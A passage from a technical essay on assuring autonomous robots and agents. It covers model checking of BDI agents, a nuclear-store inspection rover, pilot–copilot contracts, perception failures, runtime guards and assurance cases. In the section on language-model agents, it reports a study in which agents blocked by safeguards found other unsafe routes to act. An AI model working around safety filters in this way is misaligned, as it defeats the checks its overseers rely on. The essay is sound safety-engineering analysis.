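A more realistic example was an agent for satellites that fly in formation. It had to reach its assigned position and switch to a second fuel line if a thruster's first one broke. On a laptop, checking took the following times, with a somewhat different property in each row:

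| What could go wrong | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster can break | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters can break | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

When one thruster was vulnerable, AJPF proved that the satellite would come to believe it was holding its position, provided that repairs and route planning worked. When three were vulnerable, that property was too large to check in a reasonable time. The last row gives a weaker result, that the satellite ends up believing either that it is in position or that it has a broken thruster.

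The team had already tested this agent in simulation and on physical satellites in a laboratory. Model checking still exposed situations the program didn't handle, such as a new fault being reported after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre, or a thruster breaking again after repair. The team then added plans to cover these cases.

### Rules of the Air as formulas

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied AJPF to a Gwendolen agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft. They wrote 23 properties based on the Rules of the Air and on habits that experts expect of a competent pilot.

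One property was that the agent eventually deletes any belief it stores about its fuel level. AJPF found a violation in under six minutes. The agent received a fuel update at three points in each flight but deleted the old figure at only two of them, so it could hold two beliefs about its fuel level at once and approve a route for which it had too little fuel. Flight simulation had missed the fault because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. After the team added the missing deletion, AJPF confirmed the property across 365 states in just under two hours.

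Other properties lost some of their meaning when the team translated them from English into logic. One rule requires aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and a third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. The team used the same formula for all three, which means that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula doesn't include the right turn or the distance between aircraft, which depend on a route planner and a flight controller that the team assumed to work.

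The formula for completing the mission requires the agent to keep its goal until it believes the mission is complete, even if success has become impossible. Rao and Georgeff call such an agent blindly committed. This requirement might be stricter than the people in charge want. Even if a proof showed that the agent never gives up, somebody would still have to decide whether that behavior is desirable.

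Checking the rule that aircraft must stay 500 feet apart required the positions of both aircraft, which the sensor messages alone did not provide. The team built a simple model of the airspace, in which the aircraft passed each other at 1,129 feet. In the flight simulator, the same manoeuvre brought them within 820 feet. The simple model had let the aircraft change heading instantly. When the team added a realistic turn rate, the modelled distance fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator.

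The rule held either way, but an error of 309 feet could have hidden a violation. If the true distance had been 400 feet, a model with that error would have shown 709 feet. More detail doesn't always help, because a model with exact positions covers only the encounters that somebody sets up. The cruder model lets "intruder ahead" be true or false at any moment, so it covers every order of events.

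### Safe-ROS and the belief "stopped"

*Safe-ROS*, by Benjumea and colleagues, is a useful test of what such a proof is worth, because its verified agent is small enough to understand completely. Its robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, inspects a nuclear waste store. The robot is driven by ordinary, unverified navigation software, which estimates positions and plans paths by methods that can go wrong. The safety agent runs alongside this software and enforces only the 5 cm rule, under which the robot must stop immediately.

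It works like this:

1. A Java program reads the laser scan and finds the shortest distance. If that is below 5 cm, it gives the agent the belief "too close".
2. The belief triggers the agent's only plan, which sends a stop signal and then adds the belief "stopped".
3. An override component sits between the navigation software and the wheels. When it receives the stop signal, it replaces every speed command with zero.

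In Gwendolen, the whole plan is:

`+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;`

The team used FRET to translate the requirement from structured English into temporal logic. AJPF can't express time limits, so "immediately" became "eventually". They verified the property □(B too_close → ◇B stopped), which means that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

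The agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it sends the signal, without checking any sensor. If the signal got lost or the brakes failed, the robot would hit the obstacle while its agent believed it had stopped, and the property would still hold. The proof doesn't cover the wheels, the distance or the time taken. The drum-store rover, moving at 0.5 metres per second, covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so stopping "eventually" could easily be too late. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't cover message delays, motor faults or perception errors.

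The proof does establish that the plan runs to its end whenever the belief "too close" appears, though with only one plan, this was never much in doubt. The result also depends on the checker having tried cases where that belief appears. The published snippet of the checking environment supplies the belief "stopped" at random but doesn't show "too close" being supplied. If the full code never supplied it either, the plan would never run during checking, and the property would hold trivially.

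A more informative design would add the belief "stopped" only after a wheel sensor reports zero speed. AJPF would then reject the original property, since that report might never come. Engineers could still prove that if a stop signal always halts the wheels and the sensor reports it, the agent eventually believes it has stopped. This design makes the property harder to satisfy, but the two conditions identify exactly which parts of the robot an inspector needs to test next.

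The team separately used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, to prove that the override component always outputs zero speed if someone has requested a stop, and otherwise passes the speed command through unchanged. This result is closer to the robot's movement than the one about beliefs, because it concerns the commands that reach the wheels. However, the proof is about a Dafny model of the component, not the Python program that runs on the robot. In the model, a stop request lasts until a message cancels it, but the team describes the real component as resuming when no new stop signals arrive, which the proof doesn't cover.

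Tests covered some of what the proofs left out. In a simulated waste store, the robot visited three inspection points and returned to its start. The safety agent stopped it so often that the team had to adjust the path planner, and the agent still intervened after that. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. The team describes the work as a proof of concept. The safety agent still shares its laser scanner and computer with the software it supervises, so one fault could disable both.

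Benjumea and colleagues also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do this agent's job. The case for an agent rests on behaviours they want to add next, such as returning safely to the door, because stopping beside a hazardous drum may be worse than moving on. Returning safely needs several decisions in sequence, so a search through every run would have more to find.

In testing, too, the program engineers check can differ from the one they deploy. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) observe in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* that BDI programs often can't run unchanged in a simulator, so developers maintain two versions and test the one they won't deploy. Their prototype runs the same agent program in simulation and in deployment. In trials with simulated drones, however, the results still depended on how finely the simulator divided each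 agent's reasoning into events.

### Contracts for a pilot and a copilot

A proof about the agent alone is of limited use when a person shares the controls. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a Soar agent that acts as copilot in a simulated air taxi, and included the human pilot in the verification. The pilot always makes the final decision.

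One scenario concerns unreliable GPS among tall buildings. The aircraft can also find its position with a laser scanner or an inertial sensor. Under the copilot's requirements, a sensor is reliable if it agrees with at least one of the others to within a set distance. If GPS disagrees with both, the copilot tells the pilot, who accepts or rejects its judgement.

The team wrote a *contract* for each partner, which sets out what that partner guarantees to do in response to what it receives. Two of the guarantees are:

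- *Pilot:* whenever the copilot reports an unreliable sensor, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" at the next step.
- *Copilot:* the sensor in use stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable one is available.

A tool called AGREE then proved properties of the team from the contracts, without examining the copilot's program. For example, it proved that if an unreliable sensor is in use, the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor failed only at the current step, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. An accident investigator would find that list useful because it covers every way the team can end up using a sensor that the copilot has judged unreliable.

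AGREE also proved that there can never be exactly one reliable sensor. This follows from the definition, because if one sensor agrees with another, the second also agrees with the first. But two sensors that share the same error also count as reliable, while the one correct sensor doesn't, and a proof that starts from the definition can't reveal this problem.

The pilot's contract is an assumption about how a person will behave, but the pilot may be busy or miss the message. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the handling of late and missing answers to future work. A designer can enforce some of the expectations through the controls, for instance by greying out the "abort landing" button except during landing.

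The contracts are also worthless unless the copilot's program satisfies its part of them. To check this, the team wrote a translator that turns Soar rules into input for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. Each rule's conditions become the conditions for a state change, and its actions become the new values. The translated model alternates between selecting a rule and applying it, a simplified form of Soar's decision cycle. Soar rules can express many preferences among operators, but the translator only distinguishes operators with priority from those without.

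They gave the model checker nuXmv 50 queries, some of which needed runs of up to 140 steps. They also had to describe how the aircraft responds to its controls, because without this the checker produced impossible counterexamples, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle.

The combination of proof and simulation exposed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two in the translation, and two in the requirements for the copilot and the pilot. Some of them are easy to picture:

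- The rules covered throttle settings below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and as a result the throttle exceeded its maximum of 1.0.
- The copilot didn't check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable, although its contract required this.
- The copilot never reset its "abort landing" flag after dealing with an aborted landing.

A mistake in the translation was more worrying, because a variable with the wrong type made nuXmv confirm properties that should have failed. The team noticed because the proofs finished suspiciously fast. Users of such tools should therefore include a few properties they know to be false and make sure the checker rejects them.

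The contract and the program didn't match perfectly either. The contract refers to a "recommended sensor", but the Soar agent has no equivalent concept, so the researchers checked the closest property they could express. The link between the proof about the team and the proof about the program therefore rests on human judgement.

### Translations and probabilities

A proof about a translated agent applies to the original only if the translation is correct. An earlier project, *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent*, translated Soar agents for another checker, Uppaal. In *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, Gall and Frühwirth (2017) translated ACT-R models into the language Constraint Handling Rules and also proved the translation sound and complete. This means that every step the original can take has a counterpart in the translation,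 and the translation adds no other steps.

Their proof is about an abstract description of ACT-R that omits timing and the utilities used to choose between competing rules. In the drum store, this description would allow an ACT-R rover with a low battery and a green reading either to go home or to move on. A property that holds for both choices also holds for the real rover, whatever its utilities are. But the translation can't be used to predict which choice the rover will make, or how long it will take.

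Ordinary model checking treats every branch alike, however unlikely it is. A probabilistic checker such as PRISM assigns a probability to each branch and calculates how likely an outcome is. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes an automatic translation from a BDI agent into PRISM. The agent can also use the PRISM model while running to compare the likely consequences of its options before choosing. Checking small models is fast. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reports that PRISM took 1.3 seconds on a model with 98 states, and another checker, Storm, took about 0.14 seconds.

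These probabilities are only as accurate as the figures people supply. Suppose the rover's detector misses a red drum 2% of the time, and the rover takes two readings at each drum. If the errors are independent, both readings miss a red drum 0.04% of the time. If the errors come from a fault that persists across both readings, the figure stays at 2%, which is 50 times higher. PRISM would calculate the probability correctly under either assumption, but an engineer has to know which one fits the detector.

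### Growth, abstraction and missing properties

A small change to the rules can make checking much harder. If the supervisor had the drum-store rover finish its patrol whatever it found, each of the 12 readings could take any of three values, and the number of possible runs would rise from 25 to 531,441. Sensor inputs multiply in the same way, so an agent that can receive 20 independent yes-or-no statements from its sensors has more than a million possible inputs at every step.

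People leave out some inputs to keep the number of cases manageable. Dennis and colleagues limited which positions, messages and faults their satellites could encounter. They took the possible messages from the programs of the other satellites, so their results don't cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown sender. They published the inputs they allowed next to each result, so readers can see what is missing. If an engineer forgets to list a possible input, the checker never tests it and gives no warning.

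People also have to think of the properties to prove. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that wouldn't evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. The home followed the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic moral theology. Among other things, the rule forbids using something bad as a means to something good, even when the good outweighs the bad.

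The home's designers assigned −1 to having the lights on, because that uses electricity, and +10 to people being safe. Turning on the lights and evacuating would have scored +9. But people needed light to find their way out, so the evacuation relied on something with a negative value as a means to their safety. That ruled it out, and the home left everyone inside.

Each value and rule looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved them. Checking the property "if there is a fire, always evacuate" exposes the fault, but only if somebody thinks to write that property. The designers couldn't agree on how to fix the home even after finding the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on, so it is no longer a means to the evacuation.

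They distinguish this kind of test from a proof that a program follows its rules. In one of their other examples, a robot ranks its options by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They used AJPF to prove that the robot would sacrifice itself only if every other option broke one of the first two laws. Model checking cannot establish whether these are good laws for a robot.

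### When a language model makes the decision

A language model has no plans with triggers and guards, so AJPF would have nothing to search. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for agents built on such models, and found none that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks.

An individual plan is much easier to check. Once the model has written a plan such as "move to 7, inspect, move to 8, inspect, return to the exit", ordinary software can check it against a temporal-logic formula before the robot moves. The result applies only to that plan. The model may write a different one in the same situation, and the software would have to check that one too.

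To get a guarantee that covers every plan, engineers can treat the language model as Dennis and colleagues treat sensors. The checker allows the model to issue any command at any moment and verifies that the surrounding software never passes on a forbidden one. *Safe-ROS* already has this structure, with its navigation software in place of the language model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, so it still holds after a model update if the available commands and the surrounding software stay the same. But it covers only the limits that someone has specified, and it can't show that the robot will do anything useful, because software that blocked every command would also pass.

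Dantas and colleagues see writing the limits down as the main bottleneck. They cite a benchmark in which language models translated plain English into PDDL, a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. If a translation is wrong, a checker can approve a dangerous plan and give people false confidence in it. Newer models may well translate better, but people still need a way to tell whether a formula means what they intended.

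Checks during operation are the most mature approach, according to the review. In a study of household agents, they cut unsafe actions by about 65%. Their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, so a series of acceptable steps can still end in failure. The rover with 20% charge at waypoint 6 could move to waypoints 7, 8 and 9 in turn without breaking a rule, using a few per cent of charge each time. Only a check of the whole plan would show that it can't get home.

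Blocking a bad action also doesn't make the model choose a good one. Dantas and colleagues describe a single study of agents without bodies that carry out transactions with software tools. The safeguards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low in certainty, and they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures.

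## When the agent's picture of the world is wrong

A proof about a BDI agent's decisions starts from the agent's beliefs, so it holds equally for a rover that detects everything and one whose dirty scanner misses things. The second of the four premises in the argument for readable agents is that those beliefs match the world. This premise is probably the weakest of the four for a robot with fixed rules and a modest job.

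### The failures a proof can't remove

Suppose workers get in the rover's way 20 times a day, and its perception software misses one in every 1,000 of them. A fault in its rules also makes it drive on in 1% of the cases where it has detected the person. The chance that it fails to stop is then:

P(drives on) = P(missed) + P(detected) × P(wrong decision)

This comes to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. Over 250 working days the rover has 5,000 such encounters and fails to stop in about 55 of them.

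Engineers now repair the rules and prove that the rover stops whenever it believes a person is in the way. The last factor drops to zero, leaving 0.1%, or five failures a year. The proof was well worth having, since it prevented 50 failures. But no further work on the rules can prevent the other five, and only better perception or some separate protection will. (Some of those five workers will step aside in time, so five failures need not mean five injuries.)

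In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in robots that rely on large neural networks. The perception system can miss a pedestrian. Less obviously, software may turn an uncertain observation into a definite statement, so that "probably clear" becomes "clear" and no later rule can recover the uncertainty. It may also convert a sound decision into the wrong physical coordinates.

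### Model-centred assurance

In *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) divide the case for a robot's safety into two parts. The robot must keep its model of the world accurate as the world changes, and it must act safely given that model. They consider the second part manageable because ordinary software can check a proposed action against the model, even if a neural network proposed it. Most of the effort should therefore go into keeping the model accurate.

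Jha and colleagues allow the model to be inexact as long as it is *safely approximate*, which means that any action that looks safe in the model must be safe in the world. Some safe actions may still look unsafe. For example, a rover that records every drum as 10 cm wider than it is will sometimes refuse a gap it could have used, but that error won't make it scrape a drum.

Safety checkers also need the agent's model to describe the world in human terms. Safety rules refer to people and obstacles, so a checker can't apply them to a list of numbers that only a neural network can interpret. This is a good argument for readable beliefs, even if no person ever reads them.

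A system can detect someone and still have no usable belief about her. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar had classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact. Its laser sensor, or lidar, then classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again. Each time the classification changed, the tracking software disregarded her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it never worked out where she was going. Without that information, the car could not have applied even a perfect rule about braking for people on a collision course.

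Jha and colleagues attribute this partly to the car giving each new sensor reading priority over everything it had already recorded. They propose reversing this order, so that the car starts with the model and uses the sensors to correct it.

### Predicting the next scan

The method is called *predictive processing*, after a theory of how the brain perceives. It runs as a loop:

1. The model predicts what each sensor should report next.
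2. The sensor's software compares this with what it actually detects. The difference is the *prediction error*.
3. If the error is small, the system adjusts the model slightly.
4. If the error is large, it counts as a *surprise*, and a slower process with general knowledge and rules of inference takes over.

Predicting a camera image from a scene is easier than inferring the scene from the image. A given scene produces a fairly predictable image, but many different scenes can produce the same one. The sensor software can also use a prediction to decide where to look. For example, it is more likely to find a scuffed lane marking if it has a rough estimate of where the marking should be.

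Step 3 resembles a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement, weighting each by its reliability. Suppose the rover drives at 0.5 metres per second towards a drum at the end of an aisle and scans five times a second, so it covers 10 cm between scans. The model puts the drum 3.00 metres away, so it predicts 2.90 metres for the next scan, with a typical error of 2 cm. The scanner measures 2.94 metres, with a typical error of 4 cm.

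The weight given to the measurement is the prediction's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors, or 2² / (2² + 4²) = 0.2. The rover therefore moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the measurement, from 2.90 to about 2.91 metres. On the next scan, something else happens:

| | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance | 2.90 m | 2.81 m |
| Measured distance | 2.94 m | 1.50 m |
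| Prediction error | 0.04 m | −1.31 m |
| Typical size of such errors | 0.045 m | 0.044 m |
| Result | Small update | Surprise |

The second error is about 30 times the typical size. If the rover treated it as an ordinary error, it would move its estimate to about 2.59 metres, where there is nothing, and would have no record of the object at 1.50 metres. So the slower process has to find out what happened.

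The rover can respond to a surprise by adjusting its sensors, its model or the world. If the scanner has picked up a reflection from a shiny drum, the rover should ignore the scanner briefly. If a worker has stepped out, it should add a new object to its model. If low sun through a doorway is dazzling the camera, it can change its own place in the world by moving into the shade. Jha and colleagues suggest that a surprise from a single sensor is probably a glitch and that a surprise from many sensors probably means the world has changed. That rule is reasonable for a car with cameras, radar and lidar, but it would be dangerous for a rover with one scanner, because a real worker and a reflection both produce a surprise from a single sensor. At its current speed, the rover reaches the object in three seconds, so it should brake before it diagnoses the surprise.

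The slower process can also prevent surprises. If a truck hides part of the road, the process can add a "ghost" to the model, an unseen vehicle with a low probability. The rover could put a ghost worker behind each tall stack of drums and slow down at the corner. Jha and colleagues argue that mistakes in this reasoning can't make the robot less safe, because such additions only make the model more cautious.

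That holds for ghosts, but not for everything they want the slower process to do. In another of their examples, a car's camera on a motorway mistakes a bicycle painted on the back of a van for a real one. The slower process reasons that bicycles are not allowed on motorways, so the object must be a van, and this removes a hazard from the model. If somebody really is cycling on the motorway, the same reasoning makes the car discard a correct observation. A rover with the rule "nobody works here after 5 p.m." could dismiss a correct detection of a late worker in the same way.

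### A blind spot that causes no surprise

The hardest case for this design is a consistent misperception. Jha and colleagues imagine a car whose sensors cannot detect red cars. Its model contains no red cars and predicts none, which matches the sensor readings, so the prediction error stays at zero until the car collides with one.

The same fault could occur in the drum store. Suppose the rover's scanner sweeps a flat plane 20 cm above the floor, and somebody parks a forklift behind a row of drums with its forks sticking out into the aisle, 10 cm off the floor. The scan passes above the forks, so the rover detects the clear aisle it predicted, and every scan adds to its evidence that the aisle is clear when it isn't.

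Jha and colleagues accept that their loop can't catch such faults while the robot is running. They say developers must eliminate them beforehand and can look for them in simulation. Engineers build a simulated world, have the perception software construct a model from simulated sensor data, and compare that model with the simulated world. Jha and colleagues think a few million miles of simulated driving, with some rain and fog, could give reasonable assurance.

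This differs from the brute-force testing they reject elsewhere, where they cite estimates of up to tens of billions of test miles for self-driving cars, because a systematic fault shows up often. If a blind spot affects 1% of encounters, the chance of missing it in 1,000 independent encounters is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. An event that occurs once in ten million encounters would almost certainly not appear in a test of that size.

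The reply works for faults that the simulation can reveal. If the simulated store has no forklifts, or the simulated scanner can see down to the floor, even a million runs will not expose the fault. A second kind of sensor is a better defence, since a camera might detect the forks and its disagreement with the scanner would cause a surprise. But this requires faults in interpreting the sensors to be independent, rare and localised, as Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2022) state in a later talk of the same title. Independence is hard to arrange because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, different sensors can share a clock, a power supply, a calibration procedure or training data.

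That survey also warns about gradual faults, which can make the loop fail in a different way. Suppose the scanner's readings drift by 1 mm per scan. With a weight of 0.2, the model follows the drift, and the prediction error settles at about 5 mm, far too small to count as a surprise. After 20 seconds, the rover's estimate is wrong by nearly 10 cm.

The 2020 paper was a proposal without mathematics or a case study. Two years later, the team had some experiments but still listed experimental validation as a need.

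### Doubt about a single image

Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, also pair a fast process with a slow one, but their slow process runs when the fast one has low confidence and there is time. The fast process is a neural network that classifies an object by its appearance. The slow one reasons about other possibilities and examines the image further.

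They argue that a network trained on pictures alone can never be perfect, because appearance doesn't define the classes that matter. A cyclist, for example, is a person who propels a wheeled vehicle by their own effort, whatever the person or vehicle looks like. Flowers tied to a bicycle's frame may confuse the network, but a reasoner that recognises the flowers can ignore them.

When there is no time to reason, the network can pass on its uncertainty by outputting more than one class. In one example, it detects a person walking a bicycle and assigns a probability of 0.55 to "cyclist", 0.40 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car". The most likely class is wrong here, but the network passes on the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, which contains both cyclist and pedestrian. The car then chooses an action that is safe for both. If the probabilities are accurate,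 the action will be safe at least 95% of the time.

But 95% is low for safety. With 20 encounters a day, the rover could base its choice on the wrong set about once a day. Raising the requirement to 99% would add "car" to the set, and the more classes a set contains, the harder it is to find an action that suits them all. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that there may be no such action.

Low confidence and surprise catch different errors. A classifier that confidently labels a van "bicycle" would not trigger the slow process, but the sudden change of label would surprise a predictive system. An object that looks ambiguous from the start might cause no surprise but still get a low confidence score. Neither method detects the forklift's forks, because the rover has no image of them to classify and no prediction that fails.

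### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Many newer robots use *world models* in a narrower sense of the term, meaning neural networks that learn to predict what will follow from each possible action. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that better predictions don't necessarily make these robots safer. A car waiting to turn across traffic may correctly predict that the crossing will probably be empty, but whether it should accelerate depends on the less likely case in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. Training that rewards likely predictions can suppress predictions of that less likely case.

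The rover's model may be well calibrated, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. But if it has no way to represent forks at ankle height, it gives them no probability at all. Ma and colleagues note that better calibration can't recover a hazard outside what the model represents.

One proposal is for engineers to treat the world model's output as conditional advice. Before the robot acts, it should check how old its observations are, whether the model applies in this setting, and whether a backup action is available. It can then act, change the plan, look more closely, wait or give up. A safety filter separate from the world model accepts, modifies or rejects the action.

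Zheng and colleagues would write such conditions into a contract for the perception software, much like the contracts that Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote for a pilot and copilot. The rover's might look like this:

- *Assumes:* the latest scan is less than 0.3 seconds old, the scanner's window is clean, and the rover is moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second.
- *Promises:* any person within 5 metres appears in the model within 0.4 seconds, placed to within 10 cm.

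If an assumption fails, the software should report "unknown" rather than guess. A monitor can then transfer control to a simpler, verified controller that slows or stops the robot, an arrangement called the *Simplex architecture*. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The neural network may propose any action, but it controls the robot only while the assumptions hold.

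This improves on waiting for a surprise, because the rover can notice a dirty window before it misses anyone. But the monitor can only check conditions it can observe. It can easily measure a scan's age, but nothing on board can check whether the model includes every person within 5 metres, since that would take a better perception system than the rover has. Evidence that the model does so has to come from testing, and Zheng and colleagues say that a threshold set by testing is not a formal guarantee. Both 2026 papers are research agendas and don't measure how many accidents these checks would prevent.

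### Guards and what they rely on

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, are less willing to rely on learned perception. From what they call the *dependability perspective*, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before anyone relies on it. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they would trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with guards. A guard is a simple, separate component that can block or override unsafe commands. Under the opposite *trustworthiness perspective*, careful training, testing and analysis can justify some confidence in the learned parts themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and place real systems somewhere between them.

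Guards work well when they don't need to understand the scene. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace, and conventional navigation equipment can check this and turn the aircraft back if needed. Many robots could have a similar virtual cage. The safety agent in *Safe-ROS* is similar in that it needs only the shortest distance in a laser scan.

Protecting people who share the robot's space is harder. A guard that relies on simple sensing is crude because it can't tell a worker from a drum. If it uses a neural network to tell them apart, it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the robot it supervises.

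The crude option has drawbacks. If the rover's guard takes 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 17.5 cm to stop from full speed. A guard set to 20 cm would work, but it would also halt the rover whenever it passed within 15 cm of a drum in a narrow aisle. Jha and colleagues give a worse case, in which a car swings wide to give a cyclist room and a simple lane-keeping guard steers it back towards the cyclist.

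Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, and the verdict depends mainly on where the guard gets its information:

| Arrangement | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| No guard | Not assured |
| Simple guard with its own conventional sensing | Assured, but its interventions may be crude |
| Conventional guard that reads the robot's own model | Not assurable, because a wrong model misleads both |
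| The same guard with a separate AI-built model | No better, because the guard's model could be the wrong one |
| Several different perception systems that feed one model, plus a guard that reads it | Weakly assured |
| The previous arrangement with a simple backup guard added | Assured, and the backup has to act less often |

The third row describes a serious problem for readable agents. Even if a guard checks every intended action against the agent's beliefs, and engineers prove the guard correct, the robot can still hit someone because the guard relies on the agent's false belief.

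The last row is an example of *defence in depth*, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from nuclear power. A plant has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that returns it to normal if it strays, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to the highest standard. Safety depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rarer.

Their shorter paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), applies this to a car. The main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unidentified obstruction at close range and brake hard. A middle system with its own AI perception could detect the obstruction earlier and change lanes as a precaution. Nobody has to prove that the middle system is safe, because it only has to reduce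 how often the emergency system is needed.

The failure rates of such layers, like those of the rover's two radiation readings, can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. In that case, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and they see no feasible way to show independence.

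They also suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. A rover might have one for aisles, with a short stopping distance and a low speed limit, and another for the open loading bay. Something then has to recognise which area the rover is in, but that is much easier than recognising people.

### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

Proofs, simulations and brake tests support different parts of the claim that a robot is safe. An *assurance case* sets out how they fit together. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and gives an argument for every step. A small case for the drum-store rover could start like this:

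- **Main claim:** at up to 0.5 metres per second, the rover doesn't drive into anyone in this store.
- **Claim 1:** it brakes whenever it believes a person is in its way. *Evidence:* model checking.
- **Claim 2:** whenever a person is in its way, it believes so in time. *Evidence:* simulation and trials with dummies.
- **Claim 3:** the brakes stop it before contact. *Evidence:* measurements on the real floor.
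- **Side condition:** there is no other way for it to drive into someone. *Evidence:* a hazard analysis.

Laying the case out this way shows that the proof supports only claim 1, not the whole argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want the smaller claims to imply the larger one strictly wherever possible, which is why the case includes the side condition. They also want a deliberate search for *defeaters*, reasons why the case might fail. One defeater here would be that the rover sometimes reverses even though its scanner faces forwards.

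They judge evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim. Suppose the claim is that the rover detects forklift forks, and the evidence is 1,000 simulated patrols without a collision. If the simulated store has no forklifts, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the measure is zero. If the patrols do include forklifts, a rover that detects forks might have a 95% chance of a clean result and one that doesn't might have a 5% chance, so the measure is 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating such figures. Asking informally whether a clean result would be just as likely if the claim were false is enough to show that the test without forklifts is worthless.

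Claim 2 will usually be the weakest, and more hours of testing help less than people expect. If a system has run for n hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Airliners are expected to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Certifiers accept aircraft because they have other grounds for confidence. If those grounds make engineers 95% sure that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure can support a forecast of about 10n more. But that prior confidence comes from understanding how the system works, so engineers may not be able to claim it for learned perception. They can claim it for a simple guard, which is perhaps the best reason to have one.

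*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also advises against combining different kinds of evidence into a single score, because each kind has its own limits. A year of operation without an accident, for example, may just mean that few people entered the store. The survey also recommends that the finished case list the changes that would require a new review.

### What the standards ask for

The main standard written specifically for this problem is IEEE 7009-2024, which covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE (2024), the engineering association that published it that July, describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. It is meant to help developers, users and regulators make those mechanisms robust, transparent and accountable. Wallace, who chairs the group that wrote the standard, calls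 it a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the literature behind it.

An earlier, more ambitious description of the project appears on StandICT.eu, a European website about standards. It includes procedures for certifying a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong", which would help a buyer compare two rovers. IEEE's summary of the published standard doesn't mention such a scale.

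A follow-on standard, P7009.1, will cover how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves anomalously. IEEE approved the project in November 2024, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in June 2026. For unmanned aircraft, an older industry standard, ASTM F3269-17, already endorses using conventional software as a guard to keep an aircraft within safe limits when its more complex functions can't be fully assured.

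A fail-safe mechanism needs a trigger, such as a worn brake, a scanner that has stopped sending data, or an observation that contradicts the agent's expectations. A rover that perceives an empty aisle where the forks are detects no anomaly, so nothing triggers the mechanism. Its developers have to find that fault before the rover enters the store, or fit a bumper switch that works regardless of what the rover perceives.

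## Agents that learn or change their goals during operation

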